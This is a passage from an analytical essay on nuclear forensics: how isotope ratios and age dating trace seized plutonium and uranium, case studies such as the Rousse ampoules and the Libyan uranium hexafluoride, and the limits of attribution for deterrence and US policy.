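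Plutonium is more informative. A reactor makes plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of it absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, 241 and 242. The ratio of plutonium-242 to plutonium-240 therefore indicates how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel. The share of plutonium-238 depends on how fast the neutrons were moving, which differs between reactor types.

To test how well plutonium reveals the type of reactor that made it, the panel modelled plutonium from several kinds of reactor, all with the same 93.8 per cent of plutonium-239. The model clearly separated fast breeder reactors, ordinary light-water power reactors, and reactors that run on natural uranium. This is less useful than it might be because governments have made much of the world's weapons plutonium in natural-uranium reactors of a few designs. Among these, plutonium from the gas-cooled British design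 that North Korea later adopted was still recognisable. But the model could not distinguish the American design from Hanford, which Russia and China reportedly used in almost identical form, from the Canadian design used to make Indian and Pakistani military plutonium.

Under this model, isotope ratios might distinguish North Korean plutonium from Pakistani, but not Pakistani from Russian. The panel expected real samples to differ more than modelled ones because each operator decides when to remove the fuel, which modellers cannot know in advance.

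Impurities and texture reveal how a plant processed the material. Iron and chromium can rub off stainless-steel tools. Calcium, manganese or chlorine may remain after washing with water. Traces of tributyl phosphate, a solvent, suggest that someone extracted the material from spent fuel. The size and shape of the grains in an oxide powder depend on the chemical process used to make it. If police recover a whole fuel pellet, its dimensions alone may identify the type of reactor it was made for.

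German investigators used several of these signatures in August 1994, after police arrested a man who had flown from Moscow to Munich with 363 grams of plutonium in his suitcase. About 87 per cent of it was plutonium-239. Mayer and Glaser report that the particles came in several shapes, which suggested more than one production process, and were much finer than powder from a German fuel plant. The mix of isotopes was consistent with an RBMK, the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl, and ruled out Western light-water reactors. Investigators used its decay products to date the plutonium to the end of 1979, give or take half a year.

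Laboratories learned a lot from the suitcase, but Russian experts never published their own analysis. Investigators never fully explained the case, which spanned Germany, Russia and Spain. The role of Germany's foreign intelligence service is disputed.

### How a laboratory dates uranium

Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years, the time it takes half of any quantity to decay. When a plant purifies uranium, it removes the thorium. New thorium then accumulates at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plant purified the uranium.

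The calculation needs only the decay constant λ, the fraction of uranium-234 atoms that decays each year:

λ = ln 2 ÷ 245,000 years ≈ 0.00000283 per year

Suppose that a plant purified the uranium t years ago and removed all the thorium. If N is the number of uranium-234 atoms, about λN of them decay each year, and each leaves one atom of thorium-230. After t years there are about λtN thorium atoms. Dividing by N gives

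thorium-230 ÷ uranium-234 ≈ λt

A laboratory that measures 8.5 thorium atoms for every 100,000 atoms of uranium-234 divides 0.000085 by 0.00000283 and gets 30 years.

This simple formula ignores the slow loss of uranium-234 and the decay of the thorium, which has a half-life of about 75,400 years. The exact ratio is λ ÷ (μ − λ) × (1 − e^−(μ − λ)t), where μ is thorium's decay constant. The correction is tiny for material made in the nuclear age, amounting to about a day over 30 years.

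Measuring the thorium is a bigger difficulty because there is so little of it. In the American Physical Society and AAAS model, a gram of uranium enriched to 93 per cent from natural feed contains about 9 milligrams of uranium-234, which produces about 26 billionths of a gram of thorium-230 in a year.

The method also assumes that the last purification was complete. If the plant left some thorium behind, the laboratory mistakes it for thorium formed by decay since then, and the sample looks too old. Thorium from dust or chemicals has the same effect. If somebody mixed two batches, the result lies between their dates and may not match any real event.

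Analysts can check whether purification removed all the decay products by dating the material with more than one decay chain. Uranium-235, for example, decays to protactinium-231, which behaves differently from thorium in chemical processing. If the protactinium and thorium dates match, purification probably removed both elements completely. In American weapon-grade plutonium, several pairs of plutonium and uranium isotopes generally give the same age, but the amount of americium-241, which forms from plutonium-241, often gives a considerably older one. The only reasonable explanation the panel found was that the plants had removed the uranium thoroughly but left some americium in.

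Laboratories can also date uranium without dissolving any of it. Thorium-230 decays to radium-226, which decays through a few short-lived isotopes to bismuth-214, whose gamma rays can be detected from outside the sample. *Gamma-spectrometric uranium age-dating using intrinsic efficiency calibration* describes a version of this method that works on a uniform sample of any shape. The method is harder to use on young uranium because thorium must accumulate before much radium can form, so the radium's activity grows roughly with the square of the age. In 30-year-old uranium, it is about two millionths of the activity of uranium-234. In six-year-old uranium, it is 25 times weaker still, and a laboratory would need a sensitive detector and a long measurement.

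Given enough time, age dating can be very accurate. May's *Nuclear Forensics* describes a five-centimetre cube of natural uranium found in a German forest in 2007. Scientists dated it almost certainly to the 1940s, and it may have come from Werner Heisenberg's wartime reactor project. But age dating shows when material was last purified, not when it was stolen, so investigators can conclude only that the material left the plant in its present form some time after purification.

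### The Rousse seizure

On 29 May 1999, Bulgarian border guards at Rousse, on the Danube border with Romania, became suspicious of a driver and searched his car. They found a document in Cyrillic for the purchase of uranium-235, and then a lead cylinder inside an air compressor in the boot. The cylinder held a glass ampoule with about 4 grams of fine black powder. The driver said that he had bought the material in Moldova and was on his way back after failing to sell it in Turkey. Mayer and Glaser put the arrest at the Turkish border and the amount at 10 grams, but Smith's account, which gives Rousse and 4 grams, is more detailed.

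Bulgarian scientists used a gamma detector to establish that the powder was highly enriched uranium. In February 2000 the sample went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Several other American laboratories joined the work, and the forensic analysis took nine months.

The powder was uranium oxide with 72.2 per cent uranium-235 and 12.1 per cent uranium-236. The uranium-236 figure is about nine times what the American panel's model gives for uranium recycled from a production reactor and then enriched, so this uranium must have had a different history. It had been highly enriched before it went into a reactor, where it stayed for a very long time. The powder also contained a trace of plutonium and leftover fission products such as caesium-137, as expected in uranium recovered from spent fuel.

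By a rough calculation, the reactor had consumed about half of the original uranium-235, if nobody had blended in other uranium. Mayer and Glaser give the original enrichment as 90 per cent. The other 10 per cent was mostly uranium-238, which changes little in such fuel. By the time of the seizure, uranium-238 and uranium-234 together made up nearly 16 per cent of the powder, because so many of the other atoms had split. About 64 uranium atoms therefore remained for every 100 at the start, and 46 of them were uranium-235, compared with 90 originally.

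Livermore dated the last purification to October 1993, with an uncertainty of 50 days. Achieving that precision with the thorium method would require measuring a ratio of less than two in 100,000 to within about 2 per cent.

Together, the packaging and the Cyrillic document pointed towards the former Soviet Union more directly than the uranium did. The lead container was handmade, while the ampoule inside looked factory-made. The wax around the ampoule was coloured yellow with barium chromate, a practice uncommon in North America.

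The Americans then took the unusual step of asking Russia for a second opinion. Between 2004 and 2006 the Bochvar Institute in Moscow, Russia's leading laboratory for such work, analysed 0.59 grams of the powder at American expense. According to Kristo, who works at Livermore, the institute confirmed all the American findings and also found a minor component containing aluminium that the American laboratories had missed. Both sides agreed that the uranium came from very heavily used fuel and that someone had probably been preparing it for new research-reactor fuel. But the Russians held that any nuclear state with the right processing facilities could have made the material.

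They had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was a fair reading of the laboratory evidence. The Center for Public Integrity reports that American officials believed the uranium came from Mayak, a large Russian plant in the Urals, based on its isotopes and on unpublished evidence. Smith, writing from Livermore in 2021, is more cautious. He considers the exact source inconclusive and rules out only a North American origin.

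The analysis also could not show when or how the material left its plant. Russian nuclear security was poor in October 1993. Some sites had unpaid guards and no computerised record of their stocks, according to the Center for Public Integrity. These conditions make an ordinary theft easy to believe, but the analysis could not rule out a sale by an official.

Bulgaria had no law at the time against possessing or transporting nuclear material without permission, so the judge could convict the driver only of breaking customs rules. The driver had already served his time and was released with a reduced fine.

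### Two more ampoules

Police have since seized what looks like the same material twice, in Paris in July 2001 and in Chisinau in June 2011, when they seized Balan's canister. All three consignments were in similar glass ampoules, packed in yellow wax containing barium chromate inside lead containers. Smith compiles the measurements, which different laboratories made over more than a decade.

| | Rousse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 | Chisinau, 2011 |
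|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 4 g | about 0.5 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Last purification | October 1993, ± 50 days | November 1994, ± 100 days | December 1992, ± 1 year |
| Laboratory | Livermore and other US laboratories | French Atomic Energy Commission | EU Joint Research Centre, Karlsruhe |

The small differences in enrichment among the three seizures mean little, because published figures for the Rousse sample alone differ almost as much. A list printed by the Center for Public Integrity gives 72.65 per cent for Rousse. The uranium-236 level is so unusual, and the packaging so similar, that a coincidence is hard to believe.

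The dates are more puzzling, because some thirteen months separate the Rousse and Paris purifications, much more than the stated uncertainties allow. Smith suggests that the samples may come from different production batches, which is the natural reading, but incomplete purification could also explain the gap. If the Rousse powder had kept just three atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of uranium-234, the thorium method would make it look a year too old. The Chisinau date, which the laboratory got from a few billionths of a gram on a swipe, is too imprecise to settle the question.

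Five current or former American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the intelligence agencies agreed that thieves had taken enough of this uranium from Russia for a bomb and had been showing samples to buyers ever since. The sellers did say they had more. Those in Paris offered 30 kilograms. A senior investigator in Chisinau spoke of 10, while a Moldovan court found that the gang's leader had meant to sell one kilogram. Sellers of contraband exaggerate, and these figures are too inconsistent to be strong evidence.

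The ampoules may have a less alarming explanation. A textbook by Livermore scientists compares the Rousse ampoule with those Russian plants use to store reference samples from each production run. Patrick Grant, a co-author, said that a plant might have dozens on its shelves. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, found it easy to imagine a thief "sweeping them into a suitcase and walking out". Such a thief would have several similar ampoules from different batches but no hidden stockpile, which fits the purification dates fairly well. The laboratory evidence is compatible with both this explanation and the officials' one. The officials may have had better reasons for theirs, but any such reasons are secret.

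### How far laboratories agree

The ITWG also tests laboratories by giving several of them the same material to analyse. Its members had held two such trials by the time Kristo wrote, and Smith lists these exercises among the group's regular work. The trials matter because a single laboratory can be very precise and consistently wrong, and only a comparison with others would reveal the error. The Rousse case became an unplanned test of the same kind when American and Russian scientists, whose governments had good reason to disagree, got the same results from the same powder.

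The laboratories disagreed only about what the results meant. Mayer and Glaser make the general point that laboratories can measure isotopes and impurities very accurately but remain quite uncertain about a sample's history. Kristo goes further, arguing that small gains in the precision of existing techniques are unlikely to reduce that uncertainty much. He thinks the field needs new signatures, meaning properties that depend strongly on where or how the material was made and that nobody measures yet.

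He proposes creating such a signature on purpose. A manufacturer would add to nuclear fuel a trace of an element whose isotopes are in a chosen ratio, much as makers of explosives have added "taggants" to their products. Livermore scientists simulated how various elements would behave in a reactor. They concentrated on those with an atomic mass below about 70 or above about 170, because fission produces few atoms in those ranges that could obscure the label. An investigator could read the label from a fragment, which is an advantage over a serial number. Kristo leaves open whether the additive would survive reprocessing or harm the fuel.

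Even if labelling worked, it would help mainly with material stolen from states willing to label it. Existing HEU carries no such label, and a government that planned to sell material secretly would be unlikely to add one.

### Reading the debris of an explosion

Debris analysis is the older half of the field. In 1949 American scientists confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive particles collected on airborne filters, and through the Cold War they used similar methods to study other countries' weapons. They nearly always knew whose weapon it was. After a terrorist attack, scientists would use the same methods to find out where the fuel came from.

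An explosion vaporises the device, and the vapour condenses on dust as it cools. Some of the debris stays in the crater in melted rock, some falls to the ground downwind, and some drifts away as a cloud. The crater would be too radioactive to enter for some time, so collectors would make short, carefully timed visits to the fallout area and send specially equipped aircraft through the cloud. According to the American Physical Society and AAAS, one billionth of the fission products, a few hundred billionths of a gram, would be a sufficient sample.

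Analysts need samples of bomb debris from several places. Substances that condense at high temperatures settle out early and close to the explosion, while volatile ones travel with the cloud, so any one sample has too much of some elements and too little of others. Analysts have to correct for this before they can use ratios between elements.

Fission products are the lighter atoms that remain when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. Laboratories can measure their radioactivity, correct for decay since the explosion, and calculate how many fissions a sample represents. Some of the fuel never splits, and its isotopes still reveal much of what a laboratory could have learned from the intact material, including whether it had been through a reactor and when it was last purified. Comparing the number of fissions with the amount of unsplit fuel gives some idea of how efficient the device was, and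 therefore how skilled its makers were. The explosion destroys the material's grain shape and surface finish, along with any wax or fingerprints. It also adds vaporised material from the surroundings to the debris, including soil and concrete, which contain natural uranium and thorium.

The panel's estimates of how long each answer would take assume that samples reach the laboratories promptly:

| Time | What analysts could establish | How |
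|---|---|---|
| Within about an hour | Whether the explosion was nuclear | Seismic signals, visible damage, radiation at the scene |
| Hours to days | Whether the fuel was uranium, plutonium or both | Field measurements and first samples |
| Several days after samples arrive | Isotopes in the fuel; any match with known weapons tests | Laboratory analysis |
| A week to months | Age and production history of the fuel | Repeated analysis |
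| Weeks to months | The most probable type of device | Computer reconstruction |

Learning early whether a bomb used plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) would help narrow the search for its source, but plutonium would narrow it much more. In 2008, the panel counted seven countries that had exploded a plutonium bomb and six more that had enough reactor-grade plutonium for one, whereas over 40 had enough HEU. The number with enough HEU has since fallen as countries have given up civilian stocks. Uranium would still be harder to trace, because it leaves investigators with more suspects and has fewer useful signatures.

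Governments would be under great pressure to name a culprit long before laboratories had all their results, and the panel warned that some early findings would have to be revised. May, who chaired the panel, considers this delay unimportant for small seizures but politically critical after an explosion. A shortage of staff could lengthen it. In 2008 only some 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics in the American national laboratories. The panel thought an emergency would require two or three times as many, and some of those available would be needed to look for a second bomb. Much of the debris work also still relied on labour-intensive techniques from the era of nuclear testing, when results were needed less urgently.

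North Korea's nuclear test of 9 October 2006 is a real example, although an easier one in some respects. The explosion was underground and so small that outsiders were not immediately sure it was nuclear. On 16 October the US Director of National Intelligence announced that air samples from 11 October contained radioactive debris, which confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. American officials told the New York Times that the fuel was plutonium. About two weeks after the test, the nuclear test-ban organisation's monitoring station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that fission produces. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so less than a fifth of what had escaped was left by then.

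Public confirmation that the explosion was nuclear therefore took a week, compared with the hour in the panel's timetable. It took longer mostly because the test was underground. Rock traps solid debris and lets out mainly gas, whereas a bomb in a city street would scatter unburnt fuel for miles and leave no doubt that it was nuclear. But nobody had to discover who was responsible in 2006, because North Korea had announced the test and seismometers had located it within the country.

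## From a laboratory result to a named state

To identify a state from isotope ratios and impurities, analysts need something to compare them with. Their success depends at least as much on what they have for comparison as on how well they measure the sample.

### What analysts compare a sample with

A physical sample from the suspected plant makes the best comparison. One laboratory can measure both materials on the same instruments, which removes most differences of method, and can re-examine the reference sample years later if someone invents a new test.

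A database contains only measurements. Analysts can search it quickly, and it can cover plants from which they have no sample, but they have to trust whoever made the measurements. They also have to correct for decay. Half of any plutonium-241 decays in about 14 years, so they must recalculate a composition recorded in 1990 before comparing it with a sample seized today. If nobody measured a particular impurity at the time, analysts can't use the database to compare it.

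When analysts have neither, they can model the reactor. They enter its design, the composition of the fresh fuel and how long the fuel spent inside, and calculate what plutonium the reactor would produce. This works even for a reactor that no foreigner has visited, if its design is known. The model cannot predict the impurities that a chemical plant leaves behind.

Whichever comparison they use, analysts have to allow for variation within a plant, because no plant makes exactly the same material twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seized sample has an isotope ratio of 1.30, measured to within 0.02. Batches from plant X average 1.20 and typically vary by 0.10 either way, while those from plant Y average 0.80 and vary by 0.05. The sample is about one typical deviation from X's average, which is unremarkable, and more than nine from Y's. Analysts can all but rule out Y, but they can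 say only that the sample is consistent with X, because it would be equally consistent with any other plant that makes similar material. A measurement ten times more precise would change neither conclusion, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from variation between batches.

Excluding a source is easier than identifying one. A single clear mismatch can rule out a plant, but identifying the source requires ruling out every other plant, including those that nobody has sampled. Even an exclusion can be wrong if the reference samples cover only part of what a plant made, or if a smuggler blended two batches into a powder that resembles neither.

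Several matching signatures are stronger evidence than one, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. The heavier plutonium isotopes increase together, so if one isotope ratio matches, others probably will too, and five such matches may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Impurities and grain shape come from the chemical plant, so they provide evidence that is more independent of the isotope ratios.

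### Why states withhold samples

The United States has collected reference information for decades. In 2006 it set up the Nuclear Materials Information Program, run by the Energy Department's intelligence office, to combine what the government knows about nuclear material worldwide and how well its holders guard it. In 2018 it announced an archive of nuclear materials. Staff were still adding to the databases and archives three years later, according to the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a study Congress ordered. The government keeps secret how much of the world's material these collections cover.

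Other governments have good reasons not to supply the missing samples and data. The exact composition of a country's weapons plutonium is usually a military secret, because it shows how the country ran its reactors and may help foreigners estimate how much plutonium it has made. Companies that make reactor fuel treat their recipes as commercial secrets. A government also risks being incriminated one day by a sample it hands over, perhaps over a theft it never noticed.

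The United States has also been cautious about sharing. In 2010, an earlier National Academies committee recommended that the government decide which kinds of data and methods it was willing to share.

The usual compromise is a national nuclear forensics library. Each state keeps a catalogue of its own material, under its own control, and when police seize a sample, investigators ask the state whether it is consistent with anything in the catalogue. The state can answer without revealing the catalogue. This could work well after a theft from a government that wants its material back, since the library might quickly identify the plant and even the batch. It is of little use against a government that sold the material, because that government would answer no.

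If a state refused to hand over samples after a nuclear attack, other governments would have grounds for more suspicion, but hardly for retaliation. An innocent state under suspicion would have a strong reason to cooperate and clear itself. But a state that had merely been careless with its nuclear material would have nearly as much reason to refuse as one that had sold the bomb, and an innocent state might refuse in order to protect its military secrets.

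### Origin, custody and intent in numbers

An invented example shows how these gaps affect a finding. Police seize some plutonium, and investigators consider five possible sources: states A, B, C and D, and a source nobody has sampled. Before the laboratory reports, intelligence suggests how likely each one is. For each source, the laboratory then estimates how probable the observed signature would be if the material came from there.

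Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Analysts multiply each prior probability by the corresponding probability of the signature, then divide each product by the sum of all five, which is 0.218.

| Possible source (invented) | Prior probability | Probability of the signature from this source | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
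| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 83% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 7% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Never sampled | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 9% |

The test has nearly eliminated C and D and made A by far the most likely source. The next most likely is now the unsampled source, although it began well behind B. The 0.20 in its row is the least reliable number in the table, because nobody can measure how often an unknown plant would produce this signature. The probability for A would fall to 70 per cent if the true figure were 0.60, and would rise to 91 per cent if the analysts left the row out.

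So far the investigators have only a state of origin. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that A, if it made the material, still held it when the group got it. Otherwise A had already exported it or lost it, and the custodian was somebody else. Suppose also that if A did still hold it, there is a 0.2 probability that its government handed it over knowingly. The probability of deliberate transfer by A is then

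0.83 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12

A headline could truthfully report that scientists were 83 per cent sure the plutonium came from A, even though the chance that A's government gave it to terrorists was about 12 per cent. The chance that A had lost the material through theft or an insider's sale would be much higher, at 46 per cent.

Better laboratories would barely help, because even proof beyond doubt that A made the plutonium would raise the probability of deliberate transfer only from 12 to 14 per cent. An intercepted telephone call that raised the last factor from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise that probability to 46 per cent. Origin, custody and intent are separate findings, and only origin is mainly a matter for a laboratory.

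The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* argues that forensics can help distinguish illicit acquisition from deliberate supply, and that hostile states may therefore expect forensic analysis to lead directly to American retaliation. In the example, forensic analysis establishes only the first finding, and a ruler who understood this would worry more about informers than about laboratory analysis.

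### The uranium in Libya

The United States faced this problem with material that Libya had bought. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and the next month American aircraft flew some of the programme's contents to Tennessee. They included uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into enrichment plants. Libya had received nearly two tons of it, most in a single large cylinder. The uranium was natural, not enriched.

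In May 2004 the New York Times reported that the IAEA had strong evidence that North Korea had supplied the uranium in 2001. The evidence came from interviews with members of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. On 2 February 2005 the newspaper reported that laboratory tests had led American scientists and intelligence agencies to the same conclusion with "near certainty".

The scientists had no North Korean uranium hexafluoride to compare with Libya's, so they worked by elimination. They compared Libya's with samples from other countries, found that none matched, and concluded that North Korea was the most likely remaining source.

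This method can work if the list of suspects is complete and the samples represent everything each suspect has made. Otherwise, any country that the Americans had sampled poorly would remain a suspect, just as North Korea did. In the invented example's terms, the scientists found that the material probably came from the "never sampled" row, then labeled that row with one country's name. They may have had good intelligence reasons for choosing that country, but the tests alone could not identify it.

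The material was also poorly suited to isotope analysis, because natural uranium offers little beyond the unreliable uranium-234 signature. "Near certainty" seems too strong for that evidence, unless the secret evidence was much better than what the newspapers reported.

The conclusion may still have been right. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, which would need uranium hexafluoride as feed. The plant makes it more plausible that the country could already make the compound in 2001, but does not prove it.

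The larger dispute was about who had sold the uranium to Libya. In early 2005 White House officials briefed China, Japan and South Korea on the finding, when Washington wanted their help pressuring North Korea. On 20 March the Washington Post, citing two American officials, reported that the briefings had left out Pakistan. The officials said the intelligence showed that North Korea had supplied the uranium to Pakistan, which had then sold it to Libya. They knew of no evidence that North Korea was aware of the sale to Libya. They said the administration had concealed Pakistan's role to protect a partner in the hunt for al-Qaeda.

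The White House denied misleading anyone. It said it had accurately passed on the agencies' view of the most likely source of material that had reached Libya through Khan's network.

Both accounts could be true, because the White House was describing where the uranium came from and the Post's sources were describing who had held it since. But a North Korean sale to Pakistan, which already had nuclear weapons, would have been less alarming than a sale to Libya, a new customer. It would also have made an American ally the last custodian before Libya. Even then, it would be unclear whether to blame Pakistan's government or Khan, who had publicly confessed the year before and taken the responsibility on himself.

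### Convincing other governments

Eleven days after the Post's report, a commission appointed by President Bush concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The secretary of state, Colin Powell, had presented some of those judgements to the UN Security Council in February 2003. One concerned a technical question rather like those in nuclear forensics. The CIA held that Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes for enrichment centrifuges, but the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists correctly thought the tubes were for rockets.

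A foreign government that remembers the tubes will want to see the measurements, the reference samples and the views of any experts who disagreed, not just a confident summary. The Americans may be unable to provide these. If the match depends on a sample that a spy took from a foreign plant, disclosing it could expose the spy and would certainly reveal to the plant's owner what the Americans have. If they withhold it, allies would have to take the decisive comparison on trust.

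Pressure to name a culprit quickly makes this harder, because independent laboratories would need extra time to repeat the work. The sooner an American president acted, the more he would be asking others to accept the findings without checking them.

Two cases show what technical proof can achieve against a government that denies responsibility. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. South Korea brought in investigators from several countries, including neutral Sweden, and they concluded that a North Korean torpedo had hit the ship. As the National Interest essay notes, no other culprit was plausible. North Korea denied the attack, China shielded it, and the Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker.

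The second case began in September 2017, when monitoring stations detected radioactive ruthenium-106 over much of Europe and Asia. Weather patterns pointed to Russia. According to The National Interest, an American analysis implicated Russia with high probability, and France's nuclear safety institute independently reached the same conclusion. In 2020 European scientists claimed "irrefutable proof" that the source was Mayak, but Russia has never accepted this. Mayak is also the plant that American officials suspected of having made the uranium seized at Rousse.

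The ruthenium finding was nonetheless widely believed abroad because many countries had their own measurements, anyone could check the weather records, and no one was proposing to attack Russia over the result. Uranium seized from a smuggler's car has none of these advantages, because one government usually holds all of it. Other countries could more easily check a finding based on bomb debris, since winds would carry some of it to their detectors.

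Some scientists have wanted countries to prepare together, before an attack, to prove where the nuclear material came from. In a 2006 article in Nature, Michael May, Jay Davis and Raymond Jeanloz proposed an international databank of nuclear materials. The same year, in Arms Control Today, William Dunlop and Harold Smith argued for international forensic investigations after an attack. An investigating panel could include scientists from countries that distrust one another, divide each sample among several laboratories, and publish the results side by side. American and Russian agreement on the Rousse measurements suggests that this could work.

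A panel's conclusions about blame would be much harder to protect from politics. The UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a joint team in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council, and the team closed. A nuclear panel would face the same danger if its survival depended on states it might accuse.

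Such a panel should therefore probably judge only the material's composition and origin. It could reasonably say that the debris was inconsistent with every sample from France and consistent with plutonium from a particular foreign reactor. It could not judge intent, because it would have no informers or intercepted calls. The panel could also clear a suspected country, which may be its most valuable use. The National Academies point out that forensics may be needed to prevent retaliation against the wrong country. A government under suspicion would also be more willing to give samples to a panel than to its accuser.

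Current cooperation is narrower. American and British scientists meet each year in a Nuclear Forensics User Group. The latest report on it is *National Nuclear Security Administration collaborates with UK counterparts at annual Nuclear Forensics* (2025), from NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons. NNSA's forensics director, Alison Goodsell, told the September 2025 meeting that comparable methods would let experts support joint statements of attribution. Laboratories that use comparable methods can catch each other's mistakes. But Britain also vouched for the Iraq intelligence, so its signature on a joint statement would do little to persuade the governments that most need convincing.

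### The condition of the American system

Responsibility for American nuclear forensics has moved between departments for years. In February 2010 Congress passed the Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act, which gave a legal basis to a National Technical Nuclear Forensics Center in the Department of Homeland Security. The centre's job was to coordinate and plan. Most of the scientists worked for the Energy Department's laboratories, the FBI led criminal investigations, and an Air Force centre collected and analysed debris.

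The same year, a National Academies report subtitled *A Capability at Risk* found substantial capabilities but no operational programme, because the work relied almost entirely on staff and leftover money from other programmes, mainly nuclear weapons. An NNSA official told the committee that every agency wanted to buy forensic services as needed, but none wanted to pay for the underlying capability.

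The National Academies returned to the subject in 2021 and found that the programme had improved substantially up to the end of 2016. The laboratories had better techniques, and analysts could deliver results sooner, partly because the Air Force centre had worked out which tasks they could do at the same time. In 2017 and 2018 Homeland Security and a Pentagon agency cut their funding for the programme, partly because White House and agency priorities had changed. The committee warned that without steady support the capability would "atrophy".

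Much of the National Academies' criticism concerned administration. They said no single document set out what the whole programme had to be able to do. Homeland Security's strategic plan for 2020 to 2024 was due by October 2019 and had still not appeared in April 2021. Pentagon officials disliked leaving any formal requirement unmet, so they were reluctant to set more demanding ones, and without a requirement there was no money for improvement. These problems matter because laboratories cannot hire and train radiochemists in the week after an explosion.

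On 19 January 2021, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that moved several of Homeland Security's forensic roles to NNSA. The National Academies called it a good start. One of the memorandum's main aims was to tell potential adversaries that the United States would investigate any nuclear attack and attribute it to the state or group responsible.

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, the Homeland Security office that housed the forensics centre, no longer exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) confirms that the administration proposed dismantling it and that Congress agreed in the department's spending act for fiscal year 2026. The official explanation of the bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divides the office's work among seven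 parts of the department. It gives "Technical Forensics" to the Science and Technology Directorate with $2 million, out of about $375 million in all, and does not mention the forensics centre by name.

Coyle (2026) points out in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that Congress still needs to rewrite the part of the US Code that provides for the office. The law therefore places the centre in an office that no longer exists.

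This matters less for an emergency than it might appear, because other agencies do the practical work. In January 2025 the joint task force that would collect debris after an explosion held an exercise around Schenectady, New York, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon, NNSA and FBI do presidential nuclear exercise* (2025). The task force consists of NNSA, the FBI, an Army command and the Air Force centre, but not Homeland Security. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order the department approved on 5 August 2026, makes NNSA responsible for "operational nuclear forensics".

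Although the same order allows the teams to work abroad, domestic missions come first if there are too few teams. That priority is natural for an American agency, but it would be awkward after an attack on an ally, since American declaratory policy covers such attacks too. The National Academies had already complained that the programme concentrated on attacks inside the United States, and recommended developing sensors and forensic capabilities worldwide, preferably with allies.

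The system lacks a coordinator with a clear legal mandate. The *Nuclear Forensics Authority Realignment Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 21 May 2026, would create one by establishing a National Nuclear Forensics Center inside NNSA to coordinate planning, exercises and research across the government. It would also have NNSA add forensics to its university programme. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Bill Foster and Joe Morelle and Republican Scott DesJarlais, argue that the move would give the programme direct access to NNSA's research and nuclear materials and end duplication (Office of Congressman Bill Foster, *Reps. Foster, Morelle, DesJarlais Lead Bipartisan Effort to Streamline Nuclear Technical Expertise*, 2026).

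The bill, H.R. 8969, is not law. The official House record shows that it was introduced and is before four committees, with no later action. Similar bills in 2020 and 2023 did not pass. This one may have a better chance now that Homeland Security no longer has an office to defend its share of the work, though four committees are a lot for a small bill to get through.

Even if it passes, the bill would do little about the programme's older problems. It authorises no money, and unstable funding was the main complaint in both National Academies reports. It would also repeal the whole 2010 Act without replacing the passage in which Congress urged the president to seek international agreements for tracing nuclear material and exchanging data. That passage was only advice, but it addressed the shortage of foreign samples, which a move between departments would not relieve.

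## Does the threat deter deliberate transfer?

A leader who gives or sells a bomb to terrorists may gain money or damage an enemy, but risks a much larger loss if the victims find out and strike back. Let G be the gain, L the loss, and p the chance that punishment follows. A leader who weighs these will refuse if

G < p × L

If the loss is twenty times the gain, the leader has reason to refuse once p exceeds 5 per cent, so the threat might still work even if investigators failed most of the time.

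A leader who expects to lose power anyway is harder to deter. If he sees a nine-in-ten chance that his regime will fall whatever he does, punishment threatens only his one-in-ten chance of staying in power. His expected loss if punished then shrinks from twenty times the gain to twice the gain, so p has to exceed 50 per cent to deter him.

Strictly, p is the extra risk that a leader takes on by selling. Some strategists have suggested threatening North Korea, or a short list of hostile states, with retaliation for any nuclear terrorist attack on the United States, even if nobody could trace the bomb. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, Levi (2008) rejects the idea as irresponsible and unethical. It would also be a poor deterrent, because a government that expects to be blamed for bombs it didn't supply gains less by refusing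 to sell its own.

### How often investigators find the group

Nobody can measure p for nuclear terrorism, because no terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated part of it from how often investigators had identified the perpetrators of ordinary terrorist attacks. Their sample covered more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. It came from the Global Terrorism Database, which a US research consortium compiles.

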